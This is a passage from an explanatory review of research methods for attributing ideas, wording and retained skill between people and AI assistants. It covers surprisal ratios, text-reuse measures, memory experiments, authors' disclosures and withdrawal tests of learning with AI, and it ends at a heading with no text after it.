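In the 2026 comparison, the slope of 1.22 for mixed pairs pools both partners' turns. People's turns were more novel, and an AI always replied to them. AIs also take up more of whatever they reply to. Together, these differences would push the pooled slope above 1 even if neither partner's more surprising turns had any special influence.

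### When the scorer resembles the writer

The most serious problem with surprisal is that a language model calculates it. AI-written text may score as predictable because it resembles what the scoring model would produce, which would make human contributions seem more novel than they are.

As a precaution, Fundal and colleagues chose a scorer, Google's Gemma 4, from a different family than any of the four AI writers. They also used a program to correct people's spelling before scoring, so that typos would not count as novelty. Subtracting S(T) also removes whatever makes AI text easy to predict in isolation.

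They then scored each turn in the mixed pairs after replacing its real context with part of another story chosen at random. If the scorer were only recognizing a familiar style, the wrong story should have helped it almost as much as the right one. The wrong story improved prediction by only 0.14 bits per token for people's turns and 0.32 for the models', compared with 1.82 and 2.65 for the right story. After subtracting the effect of the wrong story, the models' turns still depended on context more than people's did, by 0.67 bits per token.

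In the AI pairs, Claude's text was much harder for the scorer to predict than Qwen's, at 5.91 versus 4.27 bits per token without context. Yet context explained 50 to 64 percent of every model's text, compared with only 28 to 33 percent of people's.

These checks rule out a preference for AI-sounding sentences, but language models may also continue a given story in similar ways because they learn from much of the same writing. Gemma may predict GPT-4.1's next turn well because Gemma would have written something similar. The wrong-story test can't detect this, because taking away the correct story also takes away the similarity in how the models would continue it. Comparing four AI writers doesn't help either, since all four are language models.

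One way to avoid the problem is to compare only cases where the scorer is predicting human text, as in the middle column of the uptake table. A person's turn reduced the surprisal of the next human turn by 17.2 percent, and an AI's turn reduced it by 12.0 percent. This 5-point difference is the best evidence in the study that people's material lasts longer, though it depends on just 36 human pairs.

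Fundal and Bizzoni acknowledge that a model's surprisal may not match what human readers find novel. Researchers could also test this with people, by showing readers a story up to some point and asking them to pick the real next turn from four candidates. If readers find the AI's turns easier to pick than the human ones, the difference in novelty is not just an artifact of the model used to measure it.

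### Surprising words and useful ideas

Novelty and resonance scores don't measure whether a contribution improves the story. A writer who typed a random dictionary word at every turn would score close to the maximum for novelty, and would also score well on resonance if the AI worked each word into the plot. A turn that resolves a tangled plot may be fairly predictable and still be the best part of the story. None of the three story studies tested whether the surprising turns made the stories better.

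The mismatch is worse in office work, where many valuable contributions are unsurprising. An accountant who saves a report by correcting a column that doesn't add up would score low on novelty, because the correct number is the expected one.

Storytelling is also unusually structured, in that the partners alternate, their turns are about equally long, and every turn becomes part of the finished work. In an office chat, the person mostly gives instructions and the AI mostly writes drafts. An instruction such as "Put the costs first" may reorganize an entire report, but it is short, uses ordinary words, and doesn't appear in the report. Fundal and colleagues recommend trying their measures on argument and negotiation before assuming the pattern is general. For office documents, it makes more sense to start from the finished text and work backward.

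### How much of the finished text comes from the person

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate the share of an AI-written text's information that came from the person's input. If x is the input, y the output and S the total surprisal in bits, then

human share = (S(y) − S(y | x)) / S(y)

This calculation is the same as the one for the percentages explained by context above, but with the person's input in place of the story. Suppose an article has 1,000 bits of surprisal by itself and 700 when the scorer is given the prompt. The prompt accounts for 300 bits, so the human share is 30 percent.

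The ratio varies widely in practice. In WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, one conversation scored 93 percent, meaning the user's input made the output almost entirely predictable. Another scored 16 percent, meaning the AI filled in most of the output.

Xie and her coauthors compared the scores with people's opinions, but they gave their annotators the measure's own definition of contribution, so agreement shows only that people can apply that definition. They might have chosen a different one themselves.

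The ratio has some odd consequences:

- **Length.** If the AI adds another 1,000 bits that don't depend on the prompt, the human share in the example falls from 30 to 15 percent, though the person did nothing differently.
- **Borrowed input.** Someone who pastes in another person's article and asks for light edits gets a very high score. The measure records what entered through the prompt, whoever wrote it.
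- **Long chats.** The researcher has to keep the AI's earlier drafts out of x, or the person will get credit for them.
- **Importance.** An instruction counts according to how many words it makes predictable. Maya's request to put the purpose of the meeting first would earn little if the AI only moved a sentence.

Xie and colleagues state that contributing information is not the same as being creative. They also offer a version of their measure that estimates the human share from the output alone, for cases where nobody saved the prompt. This version also works as a detector of AI-written text, which is a reason for caution, because a person whose style resembles a chatbot's could lose credit for her own sentences.

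#### Reuse in a valuation report

A simpler approach is to compare the final document with the chat and look for shared material. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, did this for a realistic office task. They gave 34 finance freelancers ten hours each to value a fictional tire manufacturer with ChatGPT's help. They divided the job into 116 subtasks and, for each one, measured three things:

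1. **Similar meaning.** A language model compared passages of the chat with passages of the report, in overlapping chunks of 20, 50 and 100 words. Short chunks lose context, and long ones bury a borrowed sentence in unrelated text.
2. **Shared words.** A program counted words from ChatGPT's replies that also appeared in the report, ignoring common ones such as "the".
3. **Shared numbers.** It did the same for numbers, leaving out years and the numbers 1 to 20. Two people may both write "revenue", but they are unlikely to both write 48,317 by chance.

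They combined the three measures into a single usage score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most of their variation. The score captured 76 percent of it.

Experienced finance professionals rated the reports. Each extra unit of usage multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by 1.34, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. The relationship varied a lot between people. Among subtasks that came up in the chat, the multiplier was about 0.8 for someone one standard deviation below the average and 3.3 for someone one standard deviation above it, so heavier reuse was associated with lower-rated work for some freelancers. The freelancers decided what to reuse, so they may have kept the AI's text mainly where it was already good.

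Overlap can also arise without any copying from the AI. A freelancer who pastes the firm's accounts into the chat will get many of the same numbers back, and these will count as matches when they appear in her report. Reports on the same company will also share vocabulary. A useful control is to compare each report with the chats of other participants. If a report's similarity is 0.60 with its own chat and 0.45 with everyone else's, most of the 0.60 reflects the topic.

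#### Asking for ideas and reusing the wording

*Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in Venice that examines how reuse relates to who supplied the idea. The researchers asked 360 people what they would create if they could create something just by thinking, and gave them about 15 minutes to write roughly 150 words. A randomly chosen 212 of them had access to ChatGPT. Four outside raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

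Access to the AI raised scores by about 0.3 points. To find out how, Atzori and his coauthors measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar each person's text was to all the replies that person had received. Their formula gives more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. They used a language model for one step, labeling which participants had asked the AI for an idea.

Among people with access, those who asked for an idea scored 0.43 points higher than those who didn't, after adjusting for how many other questions they asked. A mediation analysis splits such a difference into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate step is reuse:

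- People who asked for an idea had a similarity 0.308 higher.
- A full point of similarity went with a score 0.870 higher.
- The indirect part is the product, 0.308 × 0.870 = 0.27.
- The direct part is what remains, 0.16.

Most of the benefit of asking for ideas thus seems to have come from using the AI's wording in the final text. This looks more like the AI replacing the person's contribution than helping them think of their own ideas.

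The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Atzori and colleagues call the direct part negligible, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.63, so it could be larger than the indirect part. The indirect part was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for text length and personal characteristics, though it remained significant when they used a graded measure of how strongly people had asked for ideas. Participants also chose whether to ask for ideas and how much to reuse, and people with no idea of their own may have been more likely both to ask and to reuse more.

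Another difficulty is that similarity doesn't show whether the ideas or wording came from the person or the AI. If someone takes the AI's idea and expresses it entirely in her own words, similarity is low, so any benefit is counted in the direct part. Similarity is very high when someone writes her own draft, asks the AI to fix the grammar and submits the result, even though the idea and most of the sentences are hers.

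The ratio from Xie and her coauthors would give a very different result for that second person. The person's own draft makes the corrected version easy to predict, so her share might be over 90 percent. That share suggests that she wrote the text, while a similarity of nearly 1 suggests that the AI did. Both numbers are correct, but only the ratio takes account of what she had written before the AI replied.

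A researcher with the full chat can avoid the contradiction by recording where each distinctive word or number first appeared. Suppose the final text has 60 distinctive words and 55 of them occur in the AI's replies. If 48 of those 55 were already in the writer's draft, the AI introduced only 7. The remaining 5 of the 60 appear nowhere in the chat, so the writer probably added them at the end.

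## Checking whether an attribution is right

A claim based on tracing ideas or wording through a chat, such as "the AI introduced 40 percent of the ideas", may be wrong. A researcher could check it against participants' memories, their ratings of their own share, a detector's results on the finished work, or authors' disclosures. These checks all concern idea attribution, the third sense of complementarity. They are weaker than they look and rarely show whether the person would have had the idea without the AI.

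### What participants remember

The simplest check is to ask the people who did the work. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well this works after a week. They asked 184 people for short ideas on eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. With it, they could paste its text and delete words but not type their own, so the researchers had a record of the source of each idea and sentence.

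About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. The estimated rates of correct answers were:

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
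| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at remembering who contributed what when the idea and the sentence had different sources. When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, they did worse than a coin toss, mostly remembering the AI's idea as their own. This is probably partly because the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, so someone who recognized her own sentence may have concluded that the idea was hers too. People looking back at a finished report also usually see the sentences without the original ideas.

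Errors in both directions partly cancel, which can make a survey look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 ideas are spread evenly over the four rows, so that 50 came from the AI. At these rates, people would correctly credit the AI with about 29 ideas and wrongly credit it with 11 of their own. The survey's estimate of the AI's share would be 40 percent, only 10 points too low, even though about 32 of the 100 labels were wrong.

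Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much. In the two mixed rows, average confidence about the idea's source was around 80 out of 100, and people were no more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

The experiment may exaggerate ordinary forgetting, since participants kept switching between working alone and with the chatbot while producing 40 brief ideas. Someone who typed her own idea into the chat and pasted it back was counted as having had AI help, so some of the answers scored as errors may have been fair claims to an idea. Still, researchers who want participants' accounts should collect them right after the session, with the chat open.

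### How participants rate their own share

A person who remembers everything can still misjudge how much each side contributed. In the ten-person trip-planning study by Kim and colleagues, participants rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, before and after reading CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. The shift of nearly 2 points reported in the paper is for execution, where participants lowered their own rating by an average of 1.8 points, presumably because the analysis reminded them how much of the plan the chatbot had written.

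Goal-shaping is closer to the question of whose ideas they were. People's ratings of themselves on it rose by only 0.2 points on average, but this is because some ratings rose and others fell. Ignoring direction, the average change was 1.0 point. Across the ten participants, the increases totaled about 6 points and the decreases about 4.

None of this shows that the second ratings were more accurate. Participants had just seen CoTrace's numbers, which may have acted as an anchor, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, participants' reports that the analysis matched their own perception are weak validation. A better test would show a random half of the participants an analysis with deliberately altered shares. If they agreed with it as readily as the other half agreed with the real analysis, their agreement would be poor evidence that the real analysis is right.

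Ratings of who did what can also reflect who the rater thinks deserves credit. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 IBM employees about imaginary writing projects with a partner randomly described as either a colleague or an AI system. Participants assigned authorship on a scale scored from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is). When each side wrote a few paragraphs, the average score was −0.16 with a human partner and −0.67 with an AI. The contributions were the same by design, so the half-point gap can't come from a mistake about what the AI did. For introducing new ideas, the gap was smaller (−0.79 against −1.03) and could be due to chance.

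People who agree on the facts can still disagree about credit, so a questionnaire should ask "Who first suggested holding the meeting on a Sunday?" rather than "How much credit does the AI deserve?" Kim and colleagues had two graduate students review the chat logs behind two students' assignments. The reviewers described broadly similar patterns of AI use, but for one of the students, one reviewer gave a grade of 0 and the other left the grade at 100.

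Some people know that AI contributed to their work but don't want to disclose it. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, IBM developers were reluctant to add the required tags to code they had written with an AI assistant. Some felt they would be embarrassed if their colleagues knew they had used one.

### What the finished work gives away

If nobody saved the chat, a researcher might try to work out from the text whether an AI was involved. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some only with each other. They then had language models predict from each proposal's research question and method which kind of team had written it. The best models were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always giving the more common answer.

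That estimate is rough. Each team submitted a first version and a revision, so there are only 35 independent cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 50s to the low 80s. The two kinds of team also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so the models may have responded partly to differences between topics. Even a perfect detector would show only that an AI took part, not which ideas it contributed.

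Chen and colleagues also found a possible bias in AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average on a five-point scale, while the human reviewers' averages for the two groups were identical. This difference between the judges falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats each team's two versions as independent. Still, the possible bias is reason enough to have people score a sample too when using an LLM judge to decide whether the AI's ideas improved the work.

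### What authors disclose

Some researchers in theoretical computer science now publish quite specific statements about what AI contributed. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves an old problem about connecting all the points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

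This statement is more believable than most self-reports because the authors are giving credit away. The problem's history also provides an unusual check on whether they would have found the ideas without AI. It had been open for decades, so the generations of specialists who failed to solve it without AI are in effect a control group.

Most work has no such history, so it helps to know what the authors had before using AI. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026) improves on a result its author had proved in a master's thesis. Given the thesis, ChatGPT suggested a different formulation, which led to a simpler analysis and the better result. Readers can compare the thesis with the paper instead of relying on the author's memory.

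Other disclosures give less to compare. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) reports that its author had a proof for networks in which every pair of points is connected, and that GPT-6 Astra then extended it to all networks. The earlier proof is a useful baseline, but it rests on the author's account. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with an initial algorithm that the authors refined and simplified. The disclosure doesn't cover what they had worked out before they had that algorithm, although they thank a colleague for conversations about the problem over the past couple of years.

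### Did the information ever exist?

*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often develop ideas with an AI over several exchanges instead of bringing it finished ones, and that nobody, including the person, ever establishes which part was whose. Disclosure rules, watermarks and chat logs all assume that there is a fact about who contributed what, and that better records would reveal it. If the paper is right, there is no such fact about these ideas for a better log to reveal.

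They accept that records work when the contributions are separate, as when an AI checks grammar. They consider it harder when a team member asks an AI to clean up shared notes before sending them around, because the cleanup may restructure the argument in a way that shifts credit for a key idea from one colleague to another.

The paper is a workshop proposal whose main demonstration is a planned group exercise. Groups will receive a final report, earlier drafts and a full log of the AI's involvement, and must work out who first had the central framing, whose position won in a disagreement, and which contributions were lost. Imteyaz and colleagues predict that groups will find no definitive answers in the log. Because the organizers construct the materials, the exercise can show that a full log may not settle who contributed what, but not how often this happens.

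They also cite the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, which supports them less than it seems to. Participants forgot where the ideas came from, but the researchers could count their errors only because they had a record of the right answers. But the experiment kept ideas and sentences apart by design, so it can't show what happens when contributions blend.

Even then, process tracing recovers a good deal about who contributed what. By comparing the notes from before and after the cleanup, a coder can see which points changed and whose name was removed from an idea. In a chat, a coder can often find who first stated a requirement, which earlier turn prompted it and who revised it later. If a person's vague complaint led an AI to suggest something that the person then changed, the right label may be "joint". Researchers should allow that label and report how often coders use it.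 If 60 percent of the ideas are joint, a single figure for "the AI's share" would be misleading.

Christoph Riedl, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* that saved prompts capture only a small part of a conversation that may last days and draw on the chatbot's memory of earlier ones. That is a good reason to save the replies and stored memories too. Imteyaz adds that people can't disclose an influence they never noticed, but a coder who reads the whole log may notice it.

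### Would the person have had the idea anyway?

As the example of the invitation's reply date showed, a log can't settle whether the AI replaced a person's idea or added a new one. Finding out takes an experiment that combines the two remedies suggested earlier, a list written beforehand and a group without AI. None of the studies of idea attribution described so far has done both. The steps are:

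1. Everyone works alone for ten minutes and lists their ideas.
2. The researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the AI. The others, the controls, continue alone for the same length of time.
3. Everyone submits a final set of ideas.
4. Coders who don't know which participants had the AI match ideas across the lists and the final sets.

Suppose Maya, who runs the tenants' group, wants ways to raise money. She lists 10 ideas and then gets access to the chatbot. Her final set has 12 ideas, 6 of them from her list. People in the control group also thought of 3 of the other 6.

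| Ideas in Maya's final set | Number | Would she have had them without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| On her list | 6 | Yes, she already did |
| New, but controls found them too | 3 | Possibly |
| New, and no control found them | 3 | Probably not |

Suppose the chatbot was the first to state 8 of the 12 ideas in the chat, including 2 that Maya had already listed but not yet typed. Based on the log alone, its share would be 67 percent. Accounting for her list lowers that to 50 percent, and accounting for the controls lowers it to as little as 25 percent.

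The 25 percent figure gives Maya too much credit, because it assumes she would have found every idea that any control found. It also depends on the number of controls. An idea that occurs to one person in ten has a 41 percent chance of turning up among 5 controls and a 99 percent chance among 50. With enough controls, almost everything the chatbot suggests would look like something people find on their own.

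Using the rate at which controls came up with each idea solves this problem. Suppose the three shared ideas occurred to 60, 30 and 10 percent of the controls who hadn't already listed them. On average, someone like Maya would then have found 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 of the three. If she would have missed the ideas that no control found, the AI accounts for about 5 of her 12 ideas, or 42 percent.

Maya also dropped 4 of the 10 ideas on her list. She might have dropped them anyway, and only the controls can show how many people usually drop. Suppose the averages for the two groups are:

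| Ideas per person | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed beforehand and kept | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| New | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| **Final set** | **12** | **10** | **+2** |

Access to the AI added 4 new ideas per person and pushed out 2 that people would otherwise have kept. Counting only the final sets of ideas would show a net gain of 2 and hide the replacement. Human raters who don't know where the ideas came from should also score them, since four weak ideas may not be worth two good ones.

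These group differences are more reliable than any estimate for Maya herself, because random assignment supports them directly. They also avoid much of the objection from Imteyaz and colleagues, because comparing the groups shows what access to the AI changed without requiring anyone to divide a blended idea between the two partners.

Coders still have to decide what counts as the same idea. "Hold a bake sale" and "sell food at events" match under a loose rule but not a strict one, so researchers should report the results under both. They should also have some participants in each group skip the list, to check whether writing it changed the results.

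Finally, a list records what a person had in mind but not where she got it. Someone who has discussed fundraising with a chatbot every week for a year may list ideas it gave her months ago, so for her the experiment measures only what the latest session added.

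## Testing what people can do without the AI

Someone who has discussed fundraising with a chatbot every week for a year may have gained ideas from it, and may also have become better or worse at thinking of them by herself. Researchers can't measure this retained skill, the fourth sense of complementarity, from her finished work or her chat log, so they have to take the AI away and see what she can do.

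### The withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures people's unassisted performance after a period of working with AI. The full version has five steps:

1. Everyone takes a test without AI.
2. The researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the AI. The controls do the same work without it.
3. The researchers remove the AI.
4. Everyone takes a second unassisted test, as hard as the first.
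5. Everyone takes another one weeks or months later, to show whether any difference lasts.

A study's conclusions depend on what the control group uses instead of the AI. The study compares AI with no help if the controls work unaided, or with the help people would otherwise have used if they have a textbook, a search engine or a human tutor. Researchers also have to decide whether to warn participants that the AI will be removed. People who expect an unassisted test may prepare for it, while losing the AI without warning is more like a system crash.

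Cheating is a serious problem in online studies. In the first pilot for the experiment on programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Cheating can bias the result in either direction. Suppose AI access truly lowers later scores by 10 points. If a quarter of the controls secretly use AI during practice and learn as little as the AI group, the measured gap shrinks to 7.5. If they also use it during the test, they may get nearly everything right, which would widen the gap.

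The number of participants needed depends on d, the size of the effect in standard deviations. A common rule of thumb is 16/d² people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. That means 64 per group for an effect of 0.5 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. Small pilots estimate d poorly. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, found an effect of 1.7. They cautiously planned for half that, and the main study found 0.74.

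### Decline, forgone learning and effort

Suppose two groups of analysts both average 60 on an unassisted test of report writing. One group then works with a chatbot for six months and the other works without it. On a second unassisted test, the chatbot group averages 54 and the other group averages 64.

The 10-point gap has two parts. The chatbot group scored 6 points below its own starting level, which is a decline. The controls gained 4 points from six months of practice, and the chatbot group missed out on that gain, which is forgone learning. If A and C are the average scores of the AI group and the controls, before (0) and after (1), and both groups start level, then

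gap = C₁ − A₁ = (A₀ − A₁) + (C₁ − C₀) = 6 + 4.

The same gap can arise in other ways:

| AI group | Controls | Gap | Decline | Learning forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 → 54 | 60 → 64 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 → 50 | 60 → 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 → 62 | 60 → 72 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without the first test, a researcher can't tell these rows apart. An employer would care a great deal about the difference, because the people in the last row are better at their jobs than they were six months ago.

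Dividing the gap into decline and forgone learning also depends on the two tests being equally hard. If the second test was 3 points harder, the groups would have scored 57 and 67 on one as hard as the first. The gap would still be 10 points, but 3 would be decline and 7 would be forgone learning. A simple safeguard is to give a random half of each group version A first and version B later, and the other half the reverse.

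Some of the gap may reflect effort rather than ability, since a person used to instant answers may be as capable as before but less willing to struggle with a hard question. Researchers can check by paying a random half of each group for every right answer on the final test. Suppose the bonus raises the chatbot group's score from 54 to 58 and the control group's from 64 to 65. The gap falls from 10 points to 7, so about 3 points came from lower effort that a bonus can restore. Recording how often people skip questions and how long they spend on them is cheaper but less conclusive.

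The later retest measures how easily people recover. If the analysts work without the chatbot for another month and then score 60, while the controls still score 64, they have recovered from the decline but have not made up the learning they missed. Such a decline may not worry a firm that can plan for a month of practice, but it should worry a hospital whose system might crash without warning.

### Fifteen minutes of instant answers

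*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading-comprehension questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do unaided.

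| | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group did worse every time. The 17-point gap in the first experiment is too large, though, because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group 43 of its 163, so more of the weak participants remained in the AI group.

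Liu and colleagues noticed this and based the exclusions in their second experiment on an unassisted pretest. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point. The gap fell to 6 points. This is the better estimate for fractions, and the drop shows how much a pretest matters even to a researcher who isn't trying to separate decline from forgone learning.

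Skipping accounts for part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group attempted 90 percent of the problems and solved 79 percent of those it attempted. If it had skipped as rarely as the control group and kept the same success rate, it would have solved about 73 percent of all the problems instead of 71. By this calculation, skipping explains about 2 points of the 6-point gap in that experiment, and about 6 points of the gap in each of the others. The calculation is rough, since people probably skip problems they would have got wrong, and they can also stop trying without pressing "skip".

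Participants earned a flat fee and were told there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the results depended heavily on willingness to try. The controls had just practiced on a series of increasingly hard problems, and the AI group may have become used to not working. That explanation is more plausible than anyone losing the ability to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, but they did not test this explanation or retest participants later.

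#### Does it matter how people ask?

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the controls. These results suggest but do not establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful.

But the people who had the AI and didn't use it solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the controls. The AI can't have taught them fractions if they didn't use it, so they were presumably more able or more determined from the start, and the three easy pretest questions didn't detect this. A similar difference in the opposite direction could explain why the answer-seekers did badly.

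One way around this is to randomize how easy it is to ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people requested more help when requests cost less. Suppose a group with cheap requests averages 6 requests and later scores 54 without help, while a group with expensive requests averages 2 and scores 58. The 4 extra requests went with a 4-point lower score, or 1 point per request. This method works only if the price affects skill through the number of requests and in no other way. That may be false if people who pay more for a hint also read it more carefully.

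The puzzle experiment's other findings depend on how participants chose to use the help. People who requested help did worse once it was removed, and how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves predicted their progress better than the number of requests they made.

### Failing to learn something new

When people use AI while learning new material, most of the harm is likely to be that they learn less than they would have without it. The best-known classroom experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, involved nearly a thousand high school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students were in Turkey, and the control group practiced math with traditional resources such as textbooks. A second group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.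 The AI sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent below the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

These percentages are relative to the controls' scores. If the controls averaged 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, the practice scores would be about 44 with GPT Base and 68 with GPT Tutor, and the GPT Base group would get 25 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful, but even GPT Tutor's much larger practice gain did not lead to better exam results.

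Some of the damage may have come from the model's mistakes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes students copying flawed answers from GPT-4 without understanding the material. A current model would make fewer errors, but better answers alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterward.

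#### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. All had more than a year of experience with the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution.

After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because an AI can easily correct syntax, and because the other skills matter more to someone who has to check an AI's work.

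*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the controls 67 percent. The largest difference was on questions about bugs. The controls had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 controls didn't.

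The gap in quiz scores reflects learning that participants missed, and perhaps some difference in effort on the quiz. Lenharo introduces this experiment as a test of whether programmers are losing skills, but the participants did not have the tested skill to begin with. The setting also encouraged shortcuts, because Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. However, participants knew that a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

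By watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
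| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the controls, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33 percent. The best and worst rows are based on only two and four people, who chose their own approach, so these results can suggest what to test in an experiment but can't yet support advice. The groups in the first and last rows both had the AI write the code, so measuring who typed it would not distinguish them, even though their quiz scores were 47 points apart.

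Failing to keep a gain once the AI is removed is also different from doing worse than the controls. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, because the consultants lost the added ability when they no longer had the AI. In such cases the AI did the work without teaching people how to do it, which may be acceptable for a task that someone does once a year.

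### Trials in which unassisted scores rose

The largest trial of 2026 suggests the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied statistics, analytics and management, then randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or one term later.

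Li and colleagues measured learning with an exam taken without AI, typically on paper and under supervision, and dropped classes that allowed AI in exams from that analysis. They compared each class with its own results from earlier years, then compared that change between the two groups. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the classes with AI (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59), which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The interval is wide despite the number of students because the researchers randomized whole classes, and students who share a teacher and an exam aren't fully independent cases.

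Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gain among younger students. Teachers in 24 of 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone used a guided-learning version of Google's chatbot in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.49). An outside company wrote and gave the tests, and teachers were told not to use the chatbot outside the designated lessons, so students very probably took the tests unaided. Students who were stronger at the start gained more.

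*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. An AI can thus replace the tutor without replacing the student's own effort, and these two kinds of replacement affect skill very differently.

#### Why the trials disagree

Li and colleagues think their result differs from earlier ones because instructors designed the tools. That is plausible, since an instructor knows where students get stuck, but the trial can't confirm it because no group used a tool that someone else had designed.

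The control groups also differ. Students in Li and colleagues' control classes didn't have the instructor's tool, but presumably many used public chatbots at home. If so, the trial compares a well-designed tool with whatever students were already doing, some of which may have been harmful. The controls in the fraction experiments had no help, so an AI could look bad there and good in a university trial even if it had the same effect on learning in both.

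In Sierra Leone, the AI came with planned lessons in which students worked in pairs and then discussed the material as a class. The control teachers had the same training but continued with their usual lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work rather than the AI. A third set of classrooms that followed the same lesson plan with printed exercises would have separated the two effects.

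People also used the AI very differently across these studies. Google found that students sought direct answers in 5 percent of their conversations, measured by volume, and that direct solutions made up 2 percent of the chatbot's messages. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of people with the AI used it mainly to get answers. An average effect of AI on learning across such different uses would not describe any of them.

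### Workers who already had the skill

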